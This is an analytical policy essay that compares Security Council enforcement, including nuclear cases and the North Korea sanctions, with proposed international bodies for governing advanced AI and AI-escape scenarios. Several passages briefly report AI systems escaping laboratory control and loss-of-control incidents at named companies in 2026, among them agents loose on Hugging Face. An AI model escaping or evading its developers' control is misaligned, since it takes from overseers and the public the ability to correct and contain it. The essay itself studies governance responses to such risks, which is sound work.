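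The permanent members' interests also affect which conflicts reach the Council's agenda, before anyone can use a veto. Binder and Golub measured how long 276 episodes of civil conflict took to reach the agenda. Fewer than 30 percent had reached it by the start of 2017. At any given time, a conflict next door to a permanent member was 80 percent less likely to reach the agenda than a similar conflict elsewhere, and one in a country allied with several permanent members was about 70 percent less likely. Conflicts that killed more civilians were more likely to reach it, but by their estimates, it would take roughly 640 additional civilian deaths in a year to offset having a permanent member next door.

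Frederking and Patane, in *Legitimacy and the UN Security Council Agenda*, had found a smaller role for the permanent members' interests in forty conflicts between 1991 and 2013. Part of the disagreement may come from their choice of cases, which left out conflicts that never killed 1,000 people in a year. Binder and Golub object that this excludes conflicts the Council might have prevented from growing.

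Lundgren and Klamberg found that, among the permanent members, Britain, France and the United States were less likely to involve the Council where their own interests were strong, perhaps because they had other ways to act, while Russia and China were more likely to. They also found that disagreement among members made a meeting more likely, which fits the Council's readiness to discuss AI in September 2026 without agreeing on what to do about it.

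All of these studies suggest that severity matters, at least for conflicts in ordinary countries. They provide much less evidence about how the Council would treat a danger inside the United States or China. A study of hundreds of crises can find that great-power interests have a modest average effect even if those interests determine the outcome of every case that directly involves a great power.

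### Four nuclear programs

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent than civil wars for a rule against developing a dangerous technology. Four states besides the permanent members now have them.

| State | Relation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strongest Council response |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined; does not confirm having weapons | In 1981, a call to accept inspections |
| India | Never joined | In 1998, condemnation and a call to stop |
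| Pakistan | Never joined | In 1998, condemnation and a call to stop |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Binding sanctions from 2006 |

The Council condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor and, in the same resolution, called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors. Israel did not open its main nuclear site, and the Council did nothing to make it comply.

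India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Council condemned the tests unanimously in resolution 1172 and repeated its earlier view that the spread of such weapons threatens peace, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States imposed its own and lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted both countries' help after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear goods agreed, at American urging, to sell India civilian nuclear technology. Pakistan also avoided a penalty after its scientist A. Q. Khan admitted in February 2004 that he had passed nuclear technology to other countries. That April the Council adopted resolution 1540, which put new duties on every state but did not single out Pakistan.

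Part of the difference in treatment is legal. India, Israel and Pakistan never promised to forgo nuclear weapons, while North Korea made that promise and broke it. Iran also made it, and came under sanctions without having built a bomb. But the Council can act even when no treaty has been broken. It could have ordered India and Pakistan to stop developing nuclear weapons, though it chose only to ask them.

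An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it punished only its own members. A government planning a dangerous project would do better to stay out than to join and be caught. A state can also become immune to enforcement if its project succeeds. It is far harder to disarm a state by force once it has a working nuclear bomb, and a state that gained a decisive lead in AI might become equally hard to stop.

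### North Korea, from sanctions to the end of the panel

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Council only asked it to reconsider. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium program for eight years and then collapsed. In February 2003 the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council, but the Council adopted no resolution on the country for more than three years, largely because China objected.

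North Korea tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear weapon on 9 October. The Council imposed sanctions five days after the nuclear test and tightened them repeatedly over the next eleven years. The main steps were:

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and missile and nuclear goods, and on luxury sales to North Korea |
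| June 2009 | Second test | Ban on all its arms exports; a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
| March 2013 | Third test | Tighter controls on banking and bulk cash |
| March 2016 | Fourth test and a satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo going in or out |
| November 2016 | Fifth test | Annual cap on coal exports |
| August 2017 | Two long-range missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron and seafood |
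| September 2017 | Sixth test | Ban on textile exports; limits on oil supplies |
| December 2017 | Another long-range missile test | Refined oil cut to 500,000 barrels a year; North Korean workers abroad to go home within two years |

All of these votes were unanimous. China accounted for about 90 percent of North Korea's trade, so the sanctions depended mostly on Chinese customs officers. The sanctions had a large effect for a time, and North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018. But North Korea kept its weapons, and its traders learned to transfer oil and coal between ships at sea.

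In December 2017 the Council declared that it would further restrict North Korea's oil supply if the country launched another long-range missile. North Korea resumed such launches in 2022. That May the United States proposed the promised restrictions, and thirteen members voted in favor, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. They could do so because the 2017 declaration required a new vote before the limits took effect. Under a reverse veto, the limits would have taken effect automatically unless the Council voted to stop them.

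Russia's position changed further when it needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine. North Korea began shipping it shells and missiles in 2023, in breach of the arms ban that Russia had voted for. The panel of experts reported on these deliveries. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, with thirteen members in favor and China abstaining. Russia's stated reason was that the Council should first agree to review the sanctions regularly and give them an end date. The panel closed on 30 April 2024, after nearly fifteen years.

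The sanctions themselves have no end date and still bind every state. Russia cannot get them lifted, because Britain, France or the United States would veto that. A Council committee still exists to oversee them, but it decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block its decisions.

Eleven governments, including South Korea, Japan and the United States, announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to replace the panel. Its first report, published in May 2025, described North Korean shipments to Russia of millions of artillery and rocket rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles during 2024. A second report, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and North Korean programmers who work abroad under false identities.

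The new team can publish without Russian consent, and the old panel's fate suggests that this is an advantage. But all eleven governments are American allies or close partners, and the team has no UN mandate to request information from other states. The old panel included Chinese and Russian experts, which made it harder for their governments to dismiss findings those experts had signed. If a purely Western body accused a Chinese AI laboratory of breaking a rule, the Chinese government would likewise find the accusation easier to dismiss.

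North Korea was no less in breach in 2024 than in 2017. What changed was its value to a permanent member.

### When the violator has a veto, or a friend with one

The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI counted in 2025, and China had about 15 percent. Both countries hold vetoes on the Security Council, so the two governments best placed to cause a catastrophe with AI could each block any Council response to it.

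Suppose the Council ruled that nobody may train an AI system above a certain size until independent inspectors have approved the safety plan.

If the American or Chinese government broke this rule in one of its own laboratories, the Council would be powerless. Abolishing the veto would change little, because no coalition would volunteer to attack either country. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite a treaty banning them, until defectors exposed the program. The treaty let other members complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The paper also describes Russia's suspension in 2023 of New START, a treaty with the United States that limited nuclear warheads. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would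 keep to the limits anyway, most likely because each wanted the other to do the same.

That kind of reciprocity is probably the only restraint available between the United States and China, and the precedents for it are poor. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

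A private company in one of these countries is easier to restrain, because its government does not always share its interests. An AI system that escapes from a Californian laboratory endangers Americans first, and the American government can shut the laboratory down under its own laws without asking the Council. But if that government depends on the company for its lead over China, it might describe a serious violation as a minor accident and veto any resolution that said otherwise. A duty to report incidents to other countries would at least help them, since a government that had already admitted what happened would find it harder to deny the danger.

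An ally of a permanent member might escape action by the Council but still face pressure from its protector. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret work on nuclear weapons, and it could threaten their security more credibly than any UN committee could. It would have similar influence over an ally whose data centers ran on American chips. But a protector uses this influence only when it disapproves of what the ally is doing and can risk a quarrel, which Russia could not easily do with North Korea in 2024.

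The rule would work best against a weak state with no protector. The Council could order other states to stop selling it chips, and a small operation might be enough to shut down a data center there. This could keep the state from sheltering a stolen or escaped model, but it would have little effect on the places the most dangerous systems come from.

Countries without a veto do have some influence over the two leaders. The Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse, without a Council vote, to supply the machines and chips that American developers need. But neither is likely to try, because Taiwan relies on the United States for its defense and the Netherlands belongs to NATO.

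### Is partial enforcement better than none?

The case for partial enforcement starts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is openly unequal. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is partly responsible. Many states were content to rely on American protection, but inspections and export controls also made a secret program much harder. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral approach to such technologies with a strong historical precedent, though they warn that it may work less well for AI.

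Fewer AI projects would also mean fewer chances for an accident. A deal between two or three governments is easier to negotiate and verify than one among twenty, so stopping other countries' projects might make a later agreement between the United States and China more likely.

Opponents can also point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's government attacked it as "nuclear apartheid" and built nuclear weapons without joining it. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped overthrow its government. North Korean officials said in 2011 that disarmament had left Libya open to attack. A state that expects the rules to protect only powerful states has a reason to build up its own power before anyone enforces them against it.

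The nuclear comparison also makes an unequal rule for AI look safer than it would be. Letting five countries keep nuclear weapons left a great danger, mainly that someone would decide to use them. An AI developer, however, might lose control of a system while building or testing it, so a rule that exempts the two leading countries would permit the activity most likely to cause a disaster. It would also protect their companies from competition, which would make it easy for Russia and others to dismiss the safety argument as a pretext.

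How much the rule reduces the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how much of the danger comes from inside the exempt states. Suppose the rule stops nine out of ten dangerous projects outside those states and none inside them. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the chance of a catastrophe over ten years, treating the two sources of danger as independent.

| Danger from exempt states and from all others | No rule | Rule for the others only | Danger from exempt states at which the rule stops helping |
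|---|---|---|---|
| 9% and 1% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| 5% and 5% | 9.8% | 5.5% | 9.3% |

In the top row, the rule helps a little, but a small increase in recklessness among the exempt states would cancel the benefit. In the bottom row, it helps a lot, and the danger from the exempt states would have to nearly double before the rule did harm.

In this example, the share of violators caught matters more than resentment. If anger at the rule doubled the number of dangerous projects elsewhere, but inspectors still stopped nine out of ten, the danger from those projects would fall to a fifth of its original level. If inspectors stopped only half, the danger would not fall at all. An unequal rule therefore seems worth having only if inspections are good and the exempt states do not respond by taking more risks.

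### Evidence that would separate the two views

Incident reports could help show where the danger is. The best-known loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, which points toward the top row of the table. But these companies disclosed their incidents, and a laboratory elsewhere might have had worse accidents and kept quiet. The comparison would be much more reliable if every large developer had to report to the same body.

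Researchers could test whether exclusion drives states to defect by tracking chip smuggling, unexplained electricity use and undeclared data centers before and after a rule took effect. They would need to compare countries under the rule with similar countries outside it, since AI projects are spreading anyway. If hidden projects grew only in the countries under the rule, the critics would have a strong case.

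The behavior of the exempt developers is just as important. With fewer competitors behind them, American and Chinese companies might spend longer testing each system before using it. If they shortened their tests instead, or their governments began refusing inspections they had once accepted, the exemption would make the largest danger worse. The rivalry between the two countries might well drive their decisions whatever happened elsewhere, and then a rule for everyone else would not change their pace.

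Countries seem to have built nuclear weapons more out of fear of a particular enemy than out of resentment at unfairness. Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand have complained for decades that the nuclear powers do not disarm, but none of them has built a bomb. India, which lost a border war to China in 1962, tested its first device ten years after China did. Pakistan began its weapons program after losing a war to India. If governments come to believe that they need their own AI to defend themselves against a neighbor's, many would probably break the rule even if it applied equally to everyone.

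## Proposed decision bodies for advanced AI compared with the Council

People who design institutions for advanced AI face the same problem the Council's founders faced in 1945: the states they most need as members are also the ones most able to cause a disaster. Their proposals differ over who decides, who is left out, what vote is required, who enforces the decision and what happens when members disagree.

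### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a model treaty to stop anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

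The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations need approval. Owners must keep chips in a monitored facility if the group is more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its first members are the United States and China. A technical body under a director-general runs the inspections and proposes changes to the limits. The number of consents required varies greatly with the decision.

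| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | The United States and China; the inspected state must also accept the inspectors |
| Allow a training run between the two limits, in any member state | An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site |
| Tighten a limit in an emergency | The director-general alone for thirty days, then the United States and China |
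| Pause a training run that looks dangerous | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes the order |
| Find a violation and impose a penalty | The United States and China |
| Amend the treaty for all members | The United States and China |
| Sabotage or bomb a dangerous project | Any one member |

Members outside the two-member Executive Council have less protection than UN members do. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, but the Executive Council's two members could rewrite this treaty for everyone. Other states may suggest amendments, join some discussions by invitation and attend a review conference every three years. A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and treaty members may still attack it later if it starts a dangerous project.

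Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join, because the two leading powers would apply pressure and states that never join would find it very hard to buy chips. They leave the Executive Council open to new members but want to keep it small, because each additional member would have a veto.

The draft works best against a dangerous project in a third country. Only two governments have to agree, and both have the experts to judge the evidence and the means to act on it.

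### If China or the United States broke the treaty

Suppose American intelligence agencies conclude that a Chinese developer is training a model far above the limit in an undeclared data center. The United States notifies China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. China answers that the building is a weather-forecasting center.

The United States asks for an inspection, and China votes no. The technical body orders the developer to pause the run, and China vetoes the order. The United States then asks the Executive Council to find a violation. Nothing in the articles on voting and disputes requires an accused member to abstain, so China would have to help convict itself. (The consensus rule covers "proactive" decisions, a word the draft doesn't define. If finding a violation is not proactive, the draft provides no other way to vote on it.)

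Article XII allows any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The evidence doesn't have to show what the developer intended, because the treaty presumes that unauthorized work above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the United States should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China also has a veto. It must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, but may do so after the attack has begun if security requires it. By joining, China has promised not to retaliate against a measured action. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterward, but cannot find that the United States acted wrongly unless the United States agrees.

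If the United States broke the treaty, China would have the same options. An American violation would probably start in a private company, and the American government would be obliged to report the training run and halt it, which it could do under its own laws. If it protected the company instead, it could block every collective measure, but the treaty would allow China or any other member to attack a data center in Texas.

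Deadlock in the Security Council therefore leaves the Charter's ban on force in place, while deadlock in the Executive Council lets every member use force on its own judgment. The unilateralist's curse then applies, limited only by how many members are able to carry out such an attack and willing to risk it.

Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no treaty can stop a government from taking action it considers necessary for its survival, and that an explicit threat deters violations better than an implicit one. An explicit article can also set limits. The draft's ban on annexation, regime change and taking resources would have made NATO's campaign in Libya much harder to justify. But the attacking state can decide for itself when the threat has ended, and no one outside the Executive Council can order it to stop.

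The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which most governments would not interpret broadly enough to cover a training run. Members might be able to consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, though lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go. States that never joined would not have given this consent.

### Time to detect a violation, and a third judge

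The draft's deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a large data center can do a lot of training in five days. The table uses the draft's assumptions about how fast H100 chips run in practice.

| Chips in a hidden data center | Time to reach the banned amount of training | Could foreign intelligence find it, according to the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
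| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | Less than 3 hours | Yes |

A site that is easy to find would therefore pass the limit long before its government had to explain anything. The danger is reduced because the limit is deliberately cautious, and a run that produced superintelligence would probably take far more computing. But governments could not count on stopping a run before it broke the rule. They would then have to decide what to do with a model that already existed and might have been copied.

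A two-member council has no good way to judge an accusation against one of its members. If China were accused and could vote, it could block a verdict. If it had to abstain, the United States alone would decide whether China was guilty. With five members, the accused could abstain and three of the other four could decide. As in the earlier example, that rule would still catch nearly all real threats if the four judged honestly. The United States and China would have to accept that three other states could rule against them, which neither has ever accepted on the Security Council.

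Scher and colleagues mention another possibility, which they left out of the draft. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's large chip clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing the chips' licenses. The license would build a reverse veto into the hardware, and neither method would require bombing. But each government could then cripple the other's AI industry in a trade dispute, and an intruder who learned to operate the switches could cripple both industries.

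### OpenAI's inspection agency

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modeled on the IAEA. It would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect their systems, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards and restrict how widely developers deployed them. Companies could start by voluntarily following the rules it would later set, and individual countries could then make those rules law.

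This agency could prevent many accidents without anyone using force. A government can withdraw a company's license far more easily than it can attack a foreign data center, and inspectors' findings would give it a reason to withdraw one. The three also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of such systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to arrange this.

The proposal included no voting rule and no procedure for dealing with a state that refused inspection. If the agency followed the IAEA closely, serious cases would go to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto action. Better inspections would make a veto more embarrassing, but Russia's treatment of the chemical weapons investigators in Syria suggests that embarrassment may not deter a permanent member.

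The 2023 proposal also included an agreed limit on how fast AI capability may grow each year. Altman and Brockman returned to this idea on 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They asked laboratories to agree on successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text.

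The decision-makers in this scheme are mostly the developers. It could be set up quickly because a handful of companies could start without a treaty. The companies would have no authority over a laboratory that refuses to join, and a company that pauses as agreed will be under pressure to resume work if a competitor breaks its word. Governments could use the companies' agreed limits to judge when to worry, but someone other than the companies would have to authorize any action against a violator.

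### Votes in proportion to investment

Some proposals would give members unequal votes without giving any of them a veto. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue for this in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members funded it and received votes in proportion to their shares.

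The American share was 61 percent at first. Important decisions needed votes exceeding the largest member's share by 12.5 points, so the United States could block them but needed support from some partners to pass them. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped each member's vote at 40 percent and split any excess equally among the other board members. A proposal could then pass with either two-thirds of the weighted vote from at least four board members or the support of all but three members, whatever their shares.

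The second way is more interesting for AI because it lets the other members overrule a powerful one if nearly all of them agree. A member with 40 percent of the vote could block a two-thirds majority by itself, but it would need three allies to block a decision made the second way.

Suppose a body of twenty states used the 1973 rules and allocated votes by share of AI computing power. The United States would start with 75 percent of the votes and China with 15 percent, based on 2025 figures for AI supercomputers. After the cap, the United States would have 40 percent, China about 17 percent, and the other eighteen states about 43 percent combined.

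| Target of the operation | What it takes to overrule the target's government |
|---|---|
| A data center in the United States | Seventeen of the other nineteen members |
| A data center in China | The United States and twelve of the other eighteen, if those eighteen have equal shares |

American allies could easily provide the second majority, so China would have little reason to join. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over Intelsat, but stayed out and founded a rival organization, Intersputnik, in 1971.

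MacAskill and Hadshar's best argument is that the United States shared control of a strategically important technology through Intelsat and got money, partners and a global market in return. Intelsat is therefore a reasonable model for a joint AI project among friendly countries, but a poor one for authorizing force. A member that lost a vote about satellites lost some money or a contract. Losing a vote about a data center could expose a member to an attack on its soil. Basing votes on computing power would also give the most influence to the states with the most to hide.

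### Shareholders and a single world project

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Nick Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which private companies develop AGI and anyone in the world, including foreign citizens and governments, may buy their shares. Shareholders choose the directors under normal corporate law, and each company's home country regulates it.

Bostrom's model needs few new institutions, and it gives outsiders a reason to let the project succeed. A government that owned a tenth of the leading developer would lose money by sabotaging it. Investors in countries without AI companies would also get a share of the profits, which none of the Council-like bodies offers them. Bostrom compares his model with government-run projects, many of which would give foreigners no stake.

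But shareholders cannot authorize one state to act on another's territory. If the company's system escaped, its home government would decide what to do, and foreign owners would have no more say than any other foreigners. The home government could also bar them from investing or seize their shares once AI became important enough to its security. A rival state that expected this would not feel much safer owning 10 percent of the company. The owners would also profit from going ahead, which makes them poor judges of whether the company has become too dangerous.

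Governments could instead allow only one advanced AI project in the world and own it jointly. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in work published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, call this an international monopoly and argue that governments should reconsider it. Many scholars and officials wanted one for atomic energy in the 1940s, when Baruch presented his plan. An AI monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than limits on many separate projects, presumably because inspectors would only have to check whether anyone else was building advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it might erode national sovereignty, and conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, verified limits or non-proliferation is most feasible.

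A monopoly would own the most capable AI services, so it could carry out defensive action without asking members for help, as the Council has had to do since 1946. That power would also make members fight much harder over who controlled it. In 1947, the great powers could not agree on who would supply ships and planes to a UN force, even though that force would have been weaker than their own. The project's computers would also need a host country. If the host government seized them during a dispute, it might take the world's lead in AI at once, and no other project would exist to resist it.

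### Deterrence without a common decision

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a system of deterrence that has no decision body. They argue that a state about to gain overwhelming power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks. If those failed, they could openly attack power plants or cooling systems, and eventually bomb data centers. A government that expected this would have less reason to race for such power.

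The arrangement's main advantage is that it applies to the strongest states, which every voting rule on the Council protects. China does not need American consent to threaten an American project. The arrangement also needs no treaty, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it largely describes what states would do anyway. They recommend that states make it more stable, for instance by building data centers away from cities and telling rivals in advance how they would respond to specific acts.

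Their proposed source of stability is very close to what Katzke and Futerman (2024) had described as a danger a few months earlier in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption behind many calls for an American race to superintelligence, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, China and Russia would have reason to attack the American project before it finished, since it could make their nuclear deterrents useless. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. An attack that seems unlikely to bring nuclear retaliation is easier to order, so these milder options could make war more likely.

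AI deterrence also leaves each state to decide when a rival has gone too far. Governments would have to respond to a training run whose results nobody can predict, whereas nuclear deterrence mostly involves responding to an attack that has happened. A false alarm would lead directly to sabotage, with no vote in which other states could object and no mandate to limit it. Article XII of the draft superintelligence agreement has the same weakness, but it at least requires a public statement and forbids reprisals.

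Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, so they think the two powers can do better. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for one of the two powers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
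| Race | 6 | 3 |

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the winner risks war and losing control of its own system. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, a side can expect 10*p* from holding back and 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Imperfect inspections would therefore be enough if they kept each side's confidence in the other's restraint above that level.

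This is encouraging, but it depends on both governments fearing what they might build. A leader who thought his engineers could control a superintelligence might value winning alone at 12 instead of 6. Racing would then be his better choice whatever the rival did, and inspections would reveal the race but not stop it.

States might cooperate for shared gains as well as out of fear. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that AI might increase the world's resources so much that fighting over shares would make little sense. If total wealth grew a thousandfold, a country with half of it would have 500 times the world's previous wealth. Taking the other half would only double that, at the risk of losing everything. A coalition could combine the offer with a threat, giving a reluctant state a secure share if it accepted inspections and sabotaging its project if it did not.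 That might persuade a medium-sized power. But the coalition would both set the terms and judge compliance, and governments compete for security and status as well as wealth.

### What governments had built by December 2026

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). His proposal excluded chip export controls. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

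The White House called the US-China AI dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after a term Trump prefers, while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, reports that the summit also produced a plan for better crisis communication between the two armed forces, but no major breakthroughs.

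The next round of the dialogue was due in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

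Talks between the United States and China on AI can easily go wrong. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

The channel could be valuable if one government learns that a system has escaped from one of its companies and tells the other government before the latter mistakes the intrusion for an attack. It would have done little in the first days of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. It also gives neither government any say over the other's response. Scher and colleagues list hotlines and secure channels among the early steps toward their treaty, which would take effect only in the fourth of six stages.

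China does not regard the bilateral talks as a substitute for the UN. In September its foreign ministry insisted that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Jiemian (2026) reported that a ministry spokeswoman objected on 16 November to dividing the field by ideology or forming exclusive circles, after the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed a declaration on AI. A Western-led body is therefore much less likely than a UN body to bind China.

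A week earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. It could still help outsiders learn of accidents sooner, since two of the companies that signed were behind the best-known incidents of that summer.

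On 23 November, António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A Secretary-General can press governments to create the framework but cannot create it for them. The deadline is ambitious, given that the Council's members could not agree in September on whether AI needs global rules.

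None of these arrangements can order a company to stop a training run or permit a state to act against one. The American and Chinese governments can use their own laws to order companies at home to stop. The Security Council is still the only body that can authorize an operation on another state's territory without that state's consent, unless the operation is in self-defense, which needs no authorization.

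### The decision rules compared

| Arrangement | Who decides | What it takes to act | Who has no vote | Who enforces | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Five permanent and ten elected members | Nine votes and no veto | 178 UN members, who must still obey | States that volunteer | No authorization; the ban on force remains |
| Draft superintelligence agreement: penalties | The United States and China | Both | All other members, who must still obey | Member states | No penalty |
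| Draft superintelligence agreement: Protective Actions | Any member | Its own judgment | The target and everyone else | The same member | It may act anyway |
| OpenAI's 2023 agency | An international authority | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Intelsat's 1973 rules | Investing members | Two-thirds of weighted votes from at least four board members, or all but three members | States outside the organization | No power to use force | The proposal fails |
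| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, under the home government's laws | A majority of shares for company decisions | People and states without shares | The home government | The home government decides |
| International monopoly | The project's joint owners | Depends on its treaty | States outside the project | The project or its owners | Depends on its treaty |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Each state able to sabotage | Its own judgment | The target and states without the means | The same state | It may act anyway |
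| US-China channel | Each government, for itself | No joint action; warnings only | All other states | Nobody | Each responds as it chooses |
| Paris Call | Each signatory, for itself | No joint action; voluntary promises | States and companies that did not sign | Nobody | Each keeps its promises or does not |
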